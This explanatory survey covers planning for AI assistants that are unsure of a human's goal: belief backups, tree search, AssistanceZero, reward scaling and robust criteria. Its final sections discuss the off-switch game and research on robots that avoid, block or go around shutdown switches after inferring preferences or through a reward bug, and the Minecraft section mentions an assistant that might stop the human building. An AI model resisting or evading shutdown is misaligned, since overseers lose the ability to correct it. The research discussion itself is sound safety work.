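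*NOPA* (2023) gives a household helper a different objective, based on the mean reward. At each step, a state's reward is the current probability that it satisfies the human's goal, minus the cost of the helper's action. The helper carries out the first action of its plan, watches the human and infers the goal again. Like the joystick user, the human keeps providing evidence about the goal by working on the task.

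### Acting on one sampled θ

Drawing a single θ from the belief and following the best policy for it takes even less computation. In the drinks problem, a robot that does this never asks, because asking is never optimal once θ is known. At p = 0.7, always bringing tea would earn 4 on average and always bringing coffee would earn −4. The robot brings tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3, so it averages only 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6.

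Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare sampling with QMDP in several of their gridworld problems. In one, the human asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The first leads to both of the gems the human is most likely to want. The second is on the quickest route to the likelier gem, but using the key there would put the other gem out of reach. A QMDP assistant opens the first door because it accounts for the loss if the human doesn't want the likelier gem. A sampling assistant sometimes opens the second door.

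Sampling did better than QMDP in the one gridworld problem where the assistant inferred the wrong goal. QMDP acted on the mistaken belief and failed, while the sampling assistant sometimes drew the right goal by chance. Sampling therefore gives some protection against a bad belief, but it leads to worse choices whenever the belief is good.

### Backing up selected beliefs

Point-based value iteration keeps the full belief backup, including the value of asking, but applies it only at a chosen set of beliefs B. At each of these beliefs, it finds the best plan that starts with one action and continues with plans from the previous round, and stores that plan's α-vector. It never stores more vectors than there are beliefs in B, however many plans are possible.

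The drinks robot that starts at p = 0.5 needs only the beliefs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The first round stores "bring coffee" at 0.2 and "bring tea" at 0.8. The second stores "ask, then follow the answer" at 0.5, giving the correct value of 4.4 there, and later rounds change nothing. But these three plans also give a value of 4.4 at p = 0.7, where the full solution gives 5.15. The method stores no plan for asking again after an unexpected answer, because such a plan would not improve the value at any belief in B.

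So the choice of beliefs matters a lot. The version used by Malik and colleagues starts with the robot's initial belief and adds others by simulation. From each belief in B, it simulates one step for every robot action and adds the resulting belief that is farthest from those already in B. This focuses the computation on beliefs the robot might actually reach.

The error in the values is at most

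(R_max − R_min) ε_B / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and ε_B is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in B. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a plan's values for different θ can differ by that many times the range of rewards. The other is there because errors from successive backups add up.

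The guarantee is often too weak to be useful. With beliefs spaced 0.1 apart in the drinks problem, every belief is within 0.05 in p of the nearest point, so ε_B is 0.1. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 20 × 0.1/0.01 = 200, although no drink is worth more than 10. The bound still shows that adding beliefs where there are gaps can reduce the error. This becomes much harder as γ approaches 1, because going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 100 times larger.

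Malik and colleagues ran the method for an hour on their kitchen game, once with the standard backup and once with their modified one, which lets the human respond to the robot's plan. With three or four ingredients, both versions reached the maximum value of 0.9025. With five, the standard version found a plan worth 0. The modified version still reached the maximum with five, six and seven. When they kept the number of ingredients fixed and used four recipes, the standard version reached 0.45 and the modified version 0.68.

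### Searching with simulated humans

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the robot's current belief, so the robot doesn't need a plan for every other belief. The best-known version for POMDPs is POMCP.

Each simulation draws a θ from the robot's belief and keeps it until the end. The robot tries an action, the simulated human responds as someone with that θ would, and so on. The search stores its results in a tree with a separate branch for each sequence of actions and responses. At each branching point h, it picks the robot action with the largest

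V(h, a_R) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a_R))

V(h, a_R) is the average return so far from taking a_R at that point, N(h) is the number of simulations that have reached the point, and N(h, a_R) is the number in which the robot took a_R there. The second term makes the search try actions it has rarely tested. When time runs out, the robot takes the action with the highest average return.

The search updates the belief without using Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.5 and asks first in 1,000 simulations of the drinks problem. The human answers "tea" in about 500 of them, and wants tea in about 400 of those. At that point in the tree, bringing tea earns 10 in about 80% of the simulations and −10 in the rest, so its average reward is close to the correct value of 6. The method fails when a real human does something that happened in few simulations, because the robot then has few or no sampled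 values of θ to represent its new belief.

POMCP works well with many states but badly with many actions, so it is a poor fit for the coordinator's joint actions. Each joint action specifies one human action for every recipe and one action for the agent. With four ingredients, each player has five actions, so four recipes give 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 joint actions. Thirty thousand simulations would average fewer than ten per joint action, even for the first move.

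Malik and colleagues' version searches only the robot's five actions. It records the average return of each human action separately for each θ, and the simulated human uses these records to choose, so the human's behaviour improves during the search along with the robot's. With four recipes and 30,000 simulations, this version achieved an average value of 0.631, compared with 0.429 for standard POMCP and 0.511 for a variant designed for teams. The results varied widely around these averages, by between 0.12 and 0.22. The advantage was clearer in the largest games, with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, which only the adapted version could solve in 30,000 simulations.

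### AssistanceZero

All the methods so far need a list of the possible values of θ, or at least a way to sample θ from the current belief. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, which is played on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, θ could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, and no computer could store a probability for each one.

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's search needs to know the next state and the reward after each move. An assistant knows neither, since the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that reads the history of states and actions and produces four outputs:

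- a probability for each assistant action, which guides the search;
- an estimate of the discounted reward still to come;
- a prediction of θ, in the form of probabilities for the type of block at each location in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

The third output replaces the explicit belief. One simulation in the search then works as follows:

1. From the current history h, the search picks the assistant action with the largest Q(h, a_R) + c π(a_R | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a_R)). Q is the average value found so far, π is the network's first output, and N counts earlier visits.
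2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the next state from the two actions and adds them to the history, giving h′.
4. It averages the reward over the network's prediction of θ at h′.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 until it reaches a history that it hasn't visited before. There the network supplies new predictions and an estimate of the remaining value.
6. It passes this estimate back up the path, adding the discounted rewards, and updates the average value of every assistant action along the way.

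After a fixed number of simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often.

Step 4 uses the prediction at h′ because, as in the exact backup, θ and the human's action are correlated. In Minecraft, the reward is the sum of one part for each player, so the assistant can use the earlier prediction, at h, for its own part. This estimate has the same average but is less noisy, because it doesn't depend on which human action the search sampled.

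Predicting each block separately loses information about how the blocks are related. If a house is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the network can only assign each wall block a 50% chance of being brick. These separate probabilities are enough to calculate the average immediate reward. A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so a block with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.4 on average. To account for the connection between blocks, the network has to change its predictions for the whole wall when the human places the first brick. It learns to do this from examples, and its predictions are not guaranteed to obey Bayes' rule.

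During training, the assistant alternates between building houses with a simulated human, choosing its actions by search, and updating its network on the results. The network learns to predict the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human's actions and the house. The simulation includes the house the human was building, so the network's predictions of θ can be scored against the right answer. The network tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25% of the house with this penalty and 18% without it. When they removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant contributed nothing useful.

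### What the Minecraft assistant achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly in response to rewards. They tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes with houses it hasn't seen in training and a simulated human who imitates real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
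|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO easily learned to build a house it could see. When it couldn't see the house, most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The reward also depended on the human's actions, which made it hard to tell whether the assistant had helped. The best version of PPO was rewarded only for its own actions and received extra training on block types. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may then gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

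AssistanceZero did as well in the test without search, using only the network's first output, as it did with search. Search was therefore useful mainly for training the network.

Sixteen people then tried a version of AssistanceZero that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with a more capable simulated human. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. The order varied to balance out the effect of practice. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed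 the others.

The game suits an assistant that learns by watching, because the human builds all the time, just as the joystick user steers all the time. The assistant can't ask questions, so the results don't show whether AssistanceZero would learn to ask when asking reduces the reward. The discount factor was only 0.95, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps. A reward 100 steps away counts for 0.6% of its full value, so the assistant has little reason to seek information that will be useful only much later.

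### Assistants built on language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The messages in a conversation would be the two players' actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the reward would cover the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask a clarifying question early.

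Ma and colleagues' system, GOOD, needs no such training. During the conversation, it prompts existing language models to propose sets of goals that the person might have, then uses another prompt to remove those that no longer fit. To rank the remaining sets, GOOD repeatedly prompts a model to judge which of two is more likely given the dialogue, and scores each set by the share of comparisons it wins. A final prompt gives the high-scoring sets to a model that chooses what to do or say next, and also lists the doubtful sets in case they are worth discussing.

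Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included the right answer, comparing them in pairs identified it every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability distribution, gave the right answer 56% to 63% of the time. But when the system had to generate its own candidates, better ranking couldn't help if the right one was missing, and every method, including a model that simply answered the question, was right only about a third of the time.

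The scores also aren't a belief in the sense the backup uses. Suppose three goals have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the comparisons are all correct, the goals score 1, 0.5 and 0. Goals with probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 get the same scores. The robot should probably ask a question in the first case and act in the second, but a planner that used these scores to average rewards couldn't tell the two cases apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this problem by using a language model only to estimate likelihoods, which they combine by Bayes' rule, but their method requires a list of every goal in advance.

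In shopping, household and programming tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that had only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. Language models played the users and gave most of the scores. On smaller sets of tasks, their scores for the assistant's actions correlated with human judges' scores at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for household tasks.

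### Learning the possible reward functions from data

A planner also needs the set of possible reward functions and the frequency of each. If nobody can supply these, the robot has to learn them from experience with many people, which can take an enormous amount of data.

Suppose half of all customers want tea, the rest want coffee, and half of all customers take sugar. If every tea drinker takes sugar and no coffee drinker does, a robot that finds out someone wants tea should add sugar. If only the coffee drinkers take sugar, it should leave the sugar out. The averages are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, the robot has to learn about both preferences from each of many customers.

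*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* studies the general problem. Each episode uses one of M reward functions, drawn at random, and the learner sees its rewards but not which function is in use. The transitions are always the same. With more reward functions, the learner may need to know how rewards in more places go together, up to 2M − 1 places at once. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the paper gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the best policy after roughly

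(SA)^d / ε² episodes, where d is the smaller of 2M − 1 and H

This leaves out factors that depend on H, M and the number of possible reward levels. With 50 states, four actions and three reward functions, (SA)⁵ is 3.2 × 10¹¹. For two reward functions, the paper proves a better bound with an exponent of 2, which gives 40,000. If rewards have no random part, the exponent grows only with the logarithm of M. But the paper proves that some problems need at least (SA)^(c√M)/ε² episodes for some constant c, so no algorithm can avoid rapid growth in every case.

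These results don't carry over directly to an assistant that sees human actions instead of rewards. They also assume that the states share no structure that would let the learner generalise between them. AssistanceZero can handle far more than three reward functions partly because houses do share structure, so a network trained on many roofs can predict the rest of a new one. Its learning problem is also easier because its simulator provides the true θ for every training episode. With real people, a designer would have to get those labels some other way, such as by asking them afterwards what they had wanted.

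## How the scale of each reward function changes the average

In the drinks example, the right drink earns 10 and the wrong one −10, whichever drink the human wants. Suppose every reward is three times as large if the human wants coffee. If p is the probability that the human wants tea, a robot that has to choose now expects 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30 from tea and 30 − 40p from coffee, so it brings coffee until p exceeds 0.75. But a coffee drinker who makes no mistakes acts the same way with either set of rewards, so the robot can't learn from that person's choices which set is right.

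In the average Σ b(θ)V_θ, multiplying V_θ by a factor has the same effect as multiplying b(θ) by it. Tripling the coffee rewards is therefore like tripling the odds that the human wants coffee. If the robot may ask once, the tripling moves the range of p in which it should ask from 0.28–0.72 to 0.54–0.89. The factor of 3 remains after every answer, but evidence can outweigh it because each answer still multiplies or divides the odds by 4.

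### Changes that leave the best plan alone

If the task lasts exactly T steps, adding a constant c_θ to R(·;θ) at every step does not change which policy has the highest average value. It adds c_θ(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy under θ. The constant can differ between values of θ, because the average still changes by the same amount for every policy.

The horizon has to be fixed. If the drinks robot earned an extra 5 at every step until the task ended, asking forever would earn 4 a step, for a discounted total of 40 with γ = 0.9. Bringing the right drink at once would earn only 15, so the robot would never stop asking.

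A potential term can vary from state to state. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole task, the additions cancel in pairs:

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀)

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, shifts every policy's value by the same amount, provided Φ is zero wherever the task ends. The discounted sum of these added terms depends only on the starting state, so each value of the human parameter θ can have its own Φ, and the robot can learn about θ along the way.

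One can also move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. Suppose a robot spills the tea 20% of the time. Rewards of 10 for a full cup and 0 for a spill average 8, and so do rewards of 12 and −8. The two versions are equivalent only at that spill rate; at 10%, they average 9 and 10.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential terms, this kind of redistribution, and multiplication by a positive number. Of these, only multiplication can change the best plan for an average over θ, and it does so whenever the factor differs between values of θ.

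### What the human's choices reveal about scale

A Boltzmann-rational human's behaviour depends only on the product βQ, so tripling the rewards has the same effect as tripling β. In the drinks example, a human who answers correctly 80% of the time would do so 98.5% of the time after either change. The robot can't tell whether such a person cares more about the drink or is more careful.

If the robot knows β, it can infer the scale from the human's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that Boltzmann-rational behaviour then determines the reward up to potential terms and redistribution. But a robot that assumes the same β for everyone will infer smaller rewards for people who make more mistakes. It will then give these people less weight when it averages over possible humans, even if they care just as much.

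Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong β does not affect the inferred ranking of policies, even if the error varies with the reward function. This helps a robot that will act on one inferred reward function, but not a robot that averages over several, because a ranking of policies doesn't determine the scale of each reward function.

A human might prefer a guaranteed cup of tea to a 60% chance of coffee, which shows how much the two drinks differ in value relative to getting nothing. But Skalse and colleagues prove that even a complete set of preferences between gambles leaves the overall scale of the reward function undetermined. Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close the options are in value, though this relies heavily on the Boltzmann formula being right.

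The general problem is partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit the same behaviour however much of it the robot sees. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens because people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

### When the robot discounts differently from the human

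The potential term is harmless only if the same discount factor appears in the term and in the plan. Suppose the human discounts by γ_H. Their behaviour can't distinguish R from R + γ_HΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the robot may infer the second when the first is true. If the robot then plans with its own γ, the additions no longer cancel:

Σ_t γ^t [γ_HΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ_H − γ) Σ_t γ^t Φ(s_{t+1})

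The first term on the right is the same for every policy, but the second depends on which states the robot visits, so it can change which policy is best.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with three states, where an agent can go straight to the last state or stop at the middle one first. Suppose a robot can bring a drink directly for a reward of 5, or go through the kitchen first and earn the same 5 one step later. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 4.5.

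Now let γ_H = 0.95 and Φ(kitchen) = 20, with Φ zero elsewhere. The inferred reward then adds 19 for entering the kitchen and subtracts 20 for leaving it. These cancel under the human's discount factor, since 19 − 0.95 × 20 = 0. The robot's discount factor is 0.9, so for the robot they add 19 − 0.9 × 20 = 1. The detour therefore appears to be worth 5.5, and the robot takes it.

Skalse and Abate's later work proves that nearly equal discount factors are not guaranteed to lead to similar policies, although they had expected this in their 2022 paper. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, however small the gap between the discount factors. Almost all pairs of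 reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

This worst-case result assumes that Φ can be as large as necessary. If Φ never exceeds M in size, the residue is at most |γ_H − γ|M/(1 − γ). A robot that chooses from a short list of reward functions written in advance may not face the problem, because the list may contain no two that differ by a potential term. But if every Φ is possible, averaging over them doesn't help, because the human's behaviour is equally likely under all of them and so the prior alone determines their relative weights.

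Skalse and colleagues show that a different kind of evidence, Boltzmann-distributed comparisons between short pieces of behaviour (including single steps), determines the reward of every possible transition if β is known. They also suggest combining evidence from several environments.

### Putting the reward functions on a common scale

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same problem when they ask how someone unsure between two moral theories should compare the stakes under each. Several of their proposals can also be used to compare the reward functions of possible humans.

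One option is to equalise ranges by rescaling each reward function so that its best and worst available outcomes are one unit apart, much as the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories. This undoes the tripling in the coffee case and returns the threshold to p = 0.5. But it gives someone who barely prefers tea the same weight as someone who can't stand coffee.

The result also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the robot could also bring milk, which is worth −10 to a tea drinker and −190 to a coffee drinker who is allergic to it. If the original rewards for tea and coffee stay the same, the tea drinker's rewards have a range of 20 and the coffee drinker's have a range of 200. After rescaling, the difference between tea and coffee is 1 for the tea drinker and only 0.1 for the coffee drinker, so the robot now brings tea whenever p is above 0.09.

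William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend equalising the variance across options instead, so that one extreme outcome doesn't fix the whole scale. In this example, this barely helps, since the threshold is still only 0.095. The variance also depends on how the designer counts the options. If the robot could bring tea in any of nine mugs and each counted as a separate option, the threshold would rise to 0.13.

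The designer can also choose a reference outcome that matters equally to everyone. The original drinks example does this implicitly, because each question lowers every human's reward by 1. If the coffee rewards are three times as large but a question still lowers the reward by 1, a coffee drinker will put up with three times as many questions to get the right drink, and the robot could in principle observe this. But people may not mind questions equally. Someone in a hurry may refuse to answer any, and the robot would conclude that they don't care what they drink.

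Giving equal weight to every reward function that fits the evidence still requires a choice of scale. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the set of such functions is unbounded, so it must be bounded before averaging. They show that a common choice, allowing only rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others to be the expert's before the robot has seen any behaviour.

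One proposal uses priors that make every deterministic policy equally likely, and derives a formula for the resulting mean reward. But such a prior depends on the available actions. If a robot has two ways to bring tea and one way to bring coffee, the prior probability that the human wants tea is 2/3.

### Alternatives to the mean

If the scales are doubtful, one might want to protect the human from a misleading average by using a worst-case criterion, under which the robot chooses the policy with the highest value under its least favourable θ. If the drinks robot has to choose now, it flips a coin, which has an expected value of 0 for either human. It does this even at p = 0.99, because the criterion does not depend on how probable each θ is.

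Tripling the coffee rewards doesn't change this plan, but adding a constant to them can. If a coffee drinker's day is 100 points worse whatever the robot brings, the coffee drinker is always the worst case, so the robot always brings coffee. The same constant wouldn't change which plan has the highest mean reward.

Minimax regret removes this problem by comparing each policy's reward with the reward a robot that knew θ would get, and minimising the largest shortfall. Constants added to the rewards cancel, but scale still matters. With equal rewards, the robot brings coffee or tea with equal probability, and the largest expected shortfall is 10. With the coffee rewards tripled, it brings tea a quarter of the time, and the expected shortfall is 15 under either θ. Lazzati and Metelli add that minimax regret is generally hard to compute, and that the shortfall is infinite for every policy unless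 one limits the size of the rewards.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, look for a compromise. They argue that planning on the mean can be too risky for a self-driving car that sees an unfamiliar object in the road, while planning for the worst case might stop the car from ever merging onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ E[V_θ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[V_θ]

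CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average value over the worst 1 − α share of the belief, which is the worst 5% when α = 0.95. Setting λ = 1 gives the mean, and lower values of λ put more weight on the bad cases.

For the drinks robot at p = 0.9 and α = 0.9, if the robot brings tea, the worst tenth of the belief is the case where the human wants coffee. The robot brings tea if λ is above 0.56 and otherwise flips a coin. Flipping the coin lowers the average from 8 to 0 but avoids a 10% chance of −10.

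Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory that can either replace machine parts at a known typical cost or leave them alone at a cost that is usually low but occasionally very high. Under a plan based on the mean, the factory never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved results in the bad cases but made the average result slightly worse.

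In a second test, a demonstrator crossed a grid using only white squares, leaving the penalty for red squares unclear. The plan for the mean reward took a shortcut through red squares. When BROIL measured results relative to the demonstrator's and λ was 0, its plan avoided red squares. When it measured total return instead, even the most cautious plan crossed one red square, because white squares might also carry a high penalty and avoiding red meant crossing more of them.

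BROIL has the scale problem too. Brown and colleagues rescale the weights in every sampled reward function to have the same length (the square root of the sum of their squares), because scaling a reward function doesn't change its optimal policy. But scaling can change which policy is best under the mean or the CVaR, since both depend on the relative sizes of returns under different reward functions. In the office-supplies game, this rescaling would increase the weight of a human with θ = 1/2 by 41% relative to one with θ = 0. In the drinks example, the robot stops flipping a coin at λ = 0.56, and tripling the coffee rewards raises that threshold to 0.83.

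### Why the alternatives lose the simple backup

The robot can use the mean in a backup because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. It can add the mean reward for the current step to the mean value of what follows, without tracking the reward it has already earned. The other criteria can be applied only to the total return under each θ.

Suppose a robot serves the same human on two days, without discounting or randomising, and gets no evidence about the human's taste in between. Bringing tea once and coffee once earns 0 in total whatever the human wants. A backup that takes the worst case separately each day gives −10 for each day and −20 overall, because it allows the human's taste to change between days.

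The best drink on the second day is the one the robot didn't bring on the first, although the world state and the belief are the same whichever drink it brought. The robot's state would have to include the reward it has earned so far under every θ. Minimax regret and CVaR have the same problem.

BROIL avoids the backup by choosing a whole policy at once. For a fixed belief, the return under each θ is linear in the expected discounted visits to each state and action, so a linear program can find the best policy. Brown and colleagues solved a 3,600-state grid on a laptop in about two minutes. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown transitions by improving a policy step by step. If the human's actions keep providing evidence, the policy must also depend on the history, and the linear program grows with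 the number of possible histories.

Defenders of the mean can reply that a well-chosen reward function already includes the human's attitude to risk. If a wrong drink is a disaster, its reward should be far below −10, and maximizing the mean will then make the robot cautious. Adding a CVaR term would count the same risk aversion twice. The mean in the factory example also includes the rare, expensive breakdowns, weighted by their probability.

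This reply is convincing if the rewards reflect how the human would choose between gambles. It is weaker if the robot inferred the rewards from everyday choices with little risk, or if people want an assistant to take fewer risks than they would take themselves. Either way, the designer needs a common scale. Planning for the most probable θ doesn't require one, but it can miss the choice that is best on average, as in the office-supplies game.

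## When the prior or the human model is wrong

A belief backup computes the plan with the highest expected reward under the robot's prior and human model. The actual person may want something the prior leaves out, or behave in a way the model doesn't allow for. These errors matter most when the human tries to stop the robot, because the robot then has to weigh the human's judgement against its own.

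### Letting the human veto an action

Suppose the drinks robot is about to bring tea at p = 0.6, and the human has an off switch. The tea's value to the human, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. A robot that decides alone gets an expected value of max(E[U], 0) = 2. If it announces its plan and waits, and the human switches it off exactly when U is negative, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)] = 6. The human knows U when choosing, so the maximum moves inside the average, as it did in the turn-based backup.

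*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative U. These results require the human's choice to depend on U. If the robot were instead switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.

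The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot grows more confident or the human makes more mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 10(p − ε). When p is above 0.5, the robot's own chance of being wrong is 1 − p, and waiting is better only if ε is smaller than that. The table gives the gain from waiting over deciding alone:

| Robot's belief in tea | Human never errs | Human errs 10% of the time | Human errs 30% of the time |
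|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a normally distributed U with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, the gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choice depends strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

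Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In their simulations, exaggerating a robot's uncertainty to make it safer made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### A prior that excludes the truth

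Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so a robot whose prior covers only tea and coffee can't learn that the human wants neither. Suppose such a human answers the robot's questions by tossing a coin. After 100 answers, one drink will on average be about eight answers ahead. Each answer in the lead multiplies the odds by 4, so the robot will favour that drink by about 65,000 to 1.

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about keeps a positive probability of acting suboptimally, however long it observes the human's orders.

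The reward function can also contain a programming mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it calculates a reward of at least 2 for either θ, compared with 1 for the safe action. If θ is 1, the human gets −50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

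Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. Carey considers several repairs:

- The designers can hard-code the robot to shut down on request. The human can then get an average of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch works. If it can, the faulty robot goes around them.
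- They can give the robot a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when its reward function is correct, and the human gets nothing.
- They can set the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expects from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit.

Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, instead of on a correct prior and reward function. The rest of the robot must still have no reason to remove or avoid the module. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes requiring robots to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, because the right response depends on the circumstances. A robot could then refuse a toddler's request, but someone has to specify the circumstances correctly.

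### A robot that has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

The robot can also infer what the human wants from the human's attempt to use the switch. Suppose the robot is carrying tea and sees the human reach for the switch. If the robot assumes that the human wants either tea or coffee and makes no mistakes, it concludes that the human wants coffee. Letting the human press the switch is now worth 0, while blocking it and fetching coffee is worth nearly 10, so the robot blocks the switch. This works well if the human does want coffee, but a human who wants neither drink gets coffee anyway and can't stop the robot.

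Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the general argument that an AI has a reason to avoid shutdown if it expects to learn its goal later. The essay grants that uncertainty can also give an AI a reason to accept shutdown. If the AI is unsure which of several very different goals is right, and the people who would take over know the right one and would pursue it fairly well, leaving matters to them may be better than any compromise the AI could choose. But the AI may do better still by staying on, learning the goal from those people, and pursuing it more effectively than they could.

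Making the right goal impossible to learn from human behaviour would not prevent this, because the AI would then have no reason to think that people would pursue the right goal if it shut down. The AI averages over any uncertainty it can never resolve, so it acts on a fixed mean reward, like the robot whose human has left. The essay suggests looking for an AI that treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that its reasoning will still be wrong after it has learned from the attempt, but offers no formal design for one.

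Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem of a wrong prior with an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to study people as long as it is unsure of the colour. But if its prior only includes the possibilities that people want paperclips of one colour or another, it will never learn that they don't want paperclips.

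None of this is a problem if the prior includes the true θ and the human model is right. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) count fading obedience as a benefit. They prove that when a human orders a robot to take actions, the best robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. The two behave identically only if the human makes no mistakes. Yudkowsky accepts in his essay that an AI with the right prior could safely stop deferring. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can write down such a prior, and what protects people if they can't.

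### Broader beliefs and signs of a bad fit

One reply is to let the robot's belief cover more possibilities. Carey's faulty robot ignores the human because it is certain of its formula. Suppose it instead gave a 10% chance to the opposite sign. Carey assumes that the human recommends the wrong action less than 1% of the time. A recommendation to take the safe action would then raise the 10% to more than 90%, and the robot would obey.

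Simulations by Milli and colleagues support including too many features in the robot's model rather than too few. Their robot had to learn how much the human cared about ten features of its actions. When its model lacked some of them, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its model had extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it needed to but eventually outperformed the robot that always obeyed. But Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and reward function is intractable, so designers will have to approximate, and the approximations may contain errors that the agent's belief doesn't cover.

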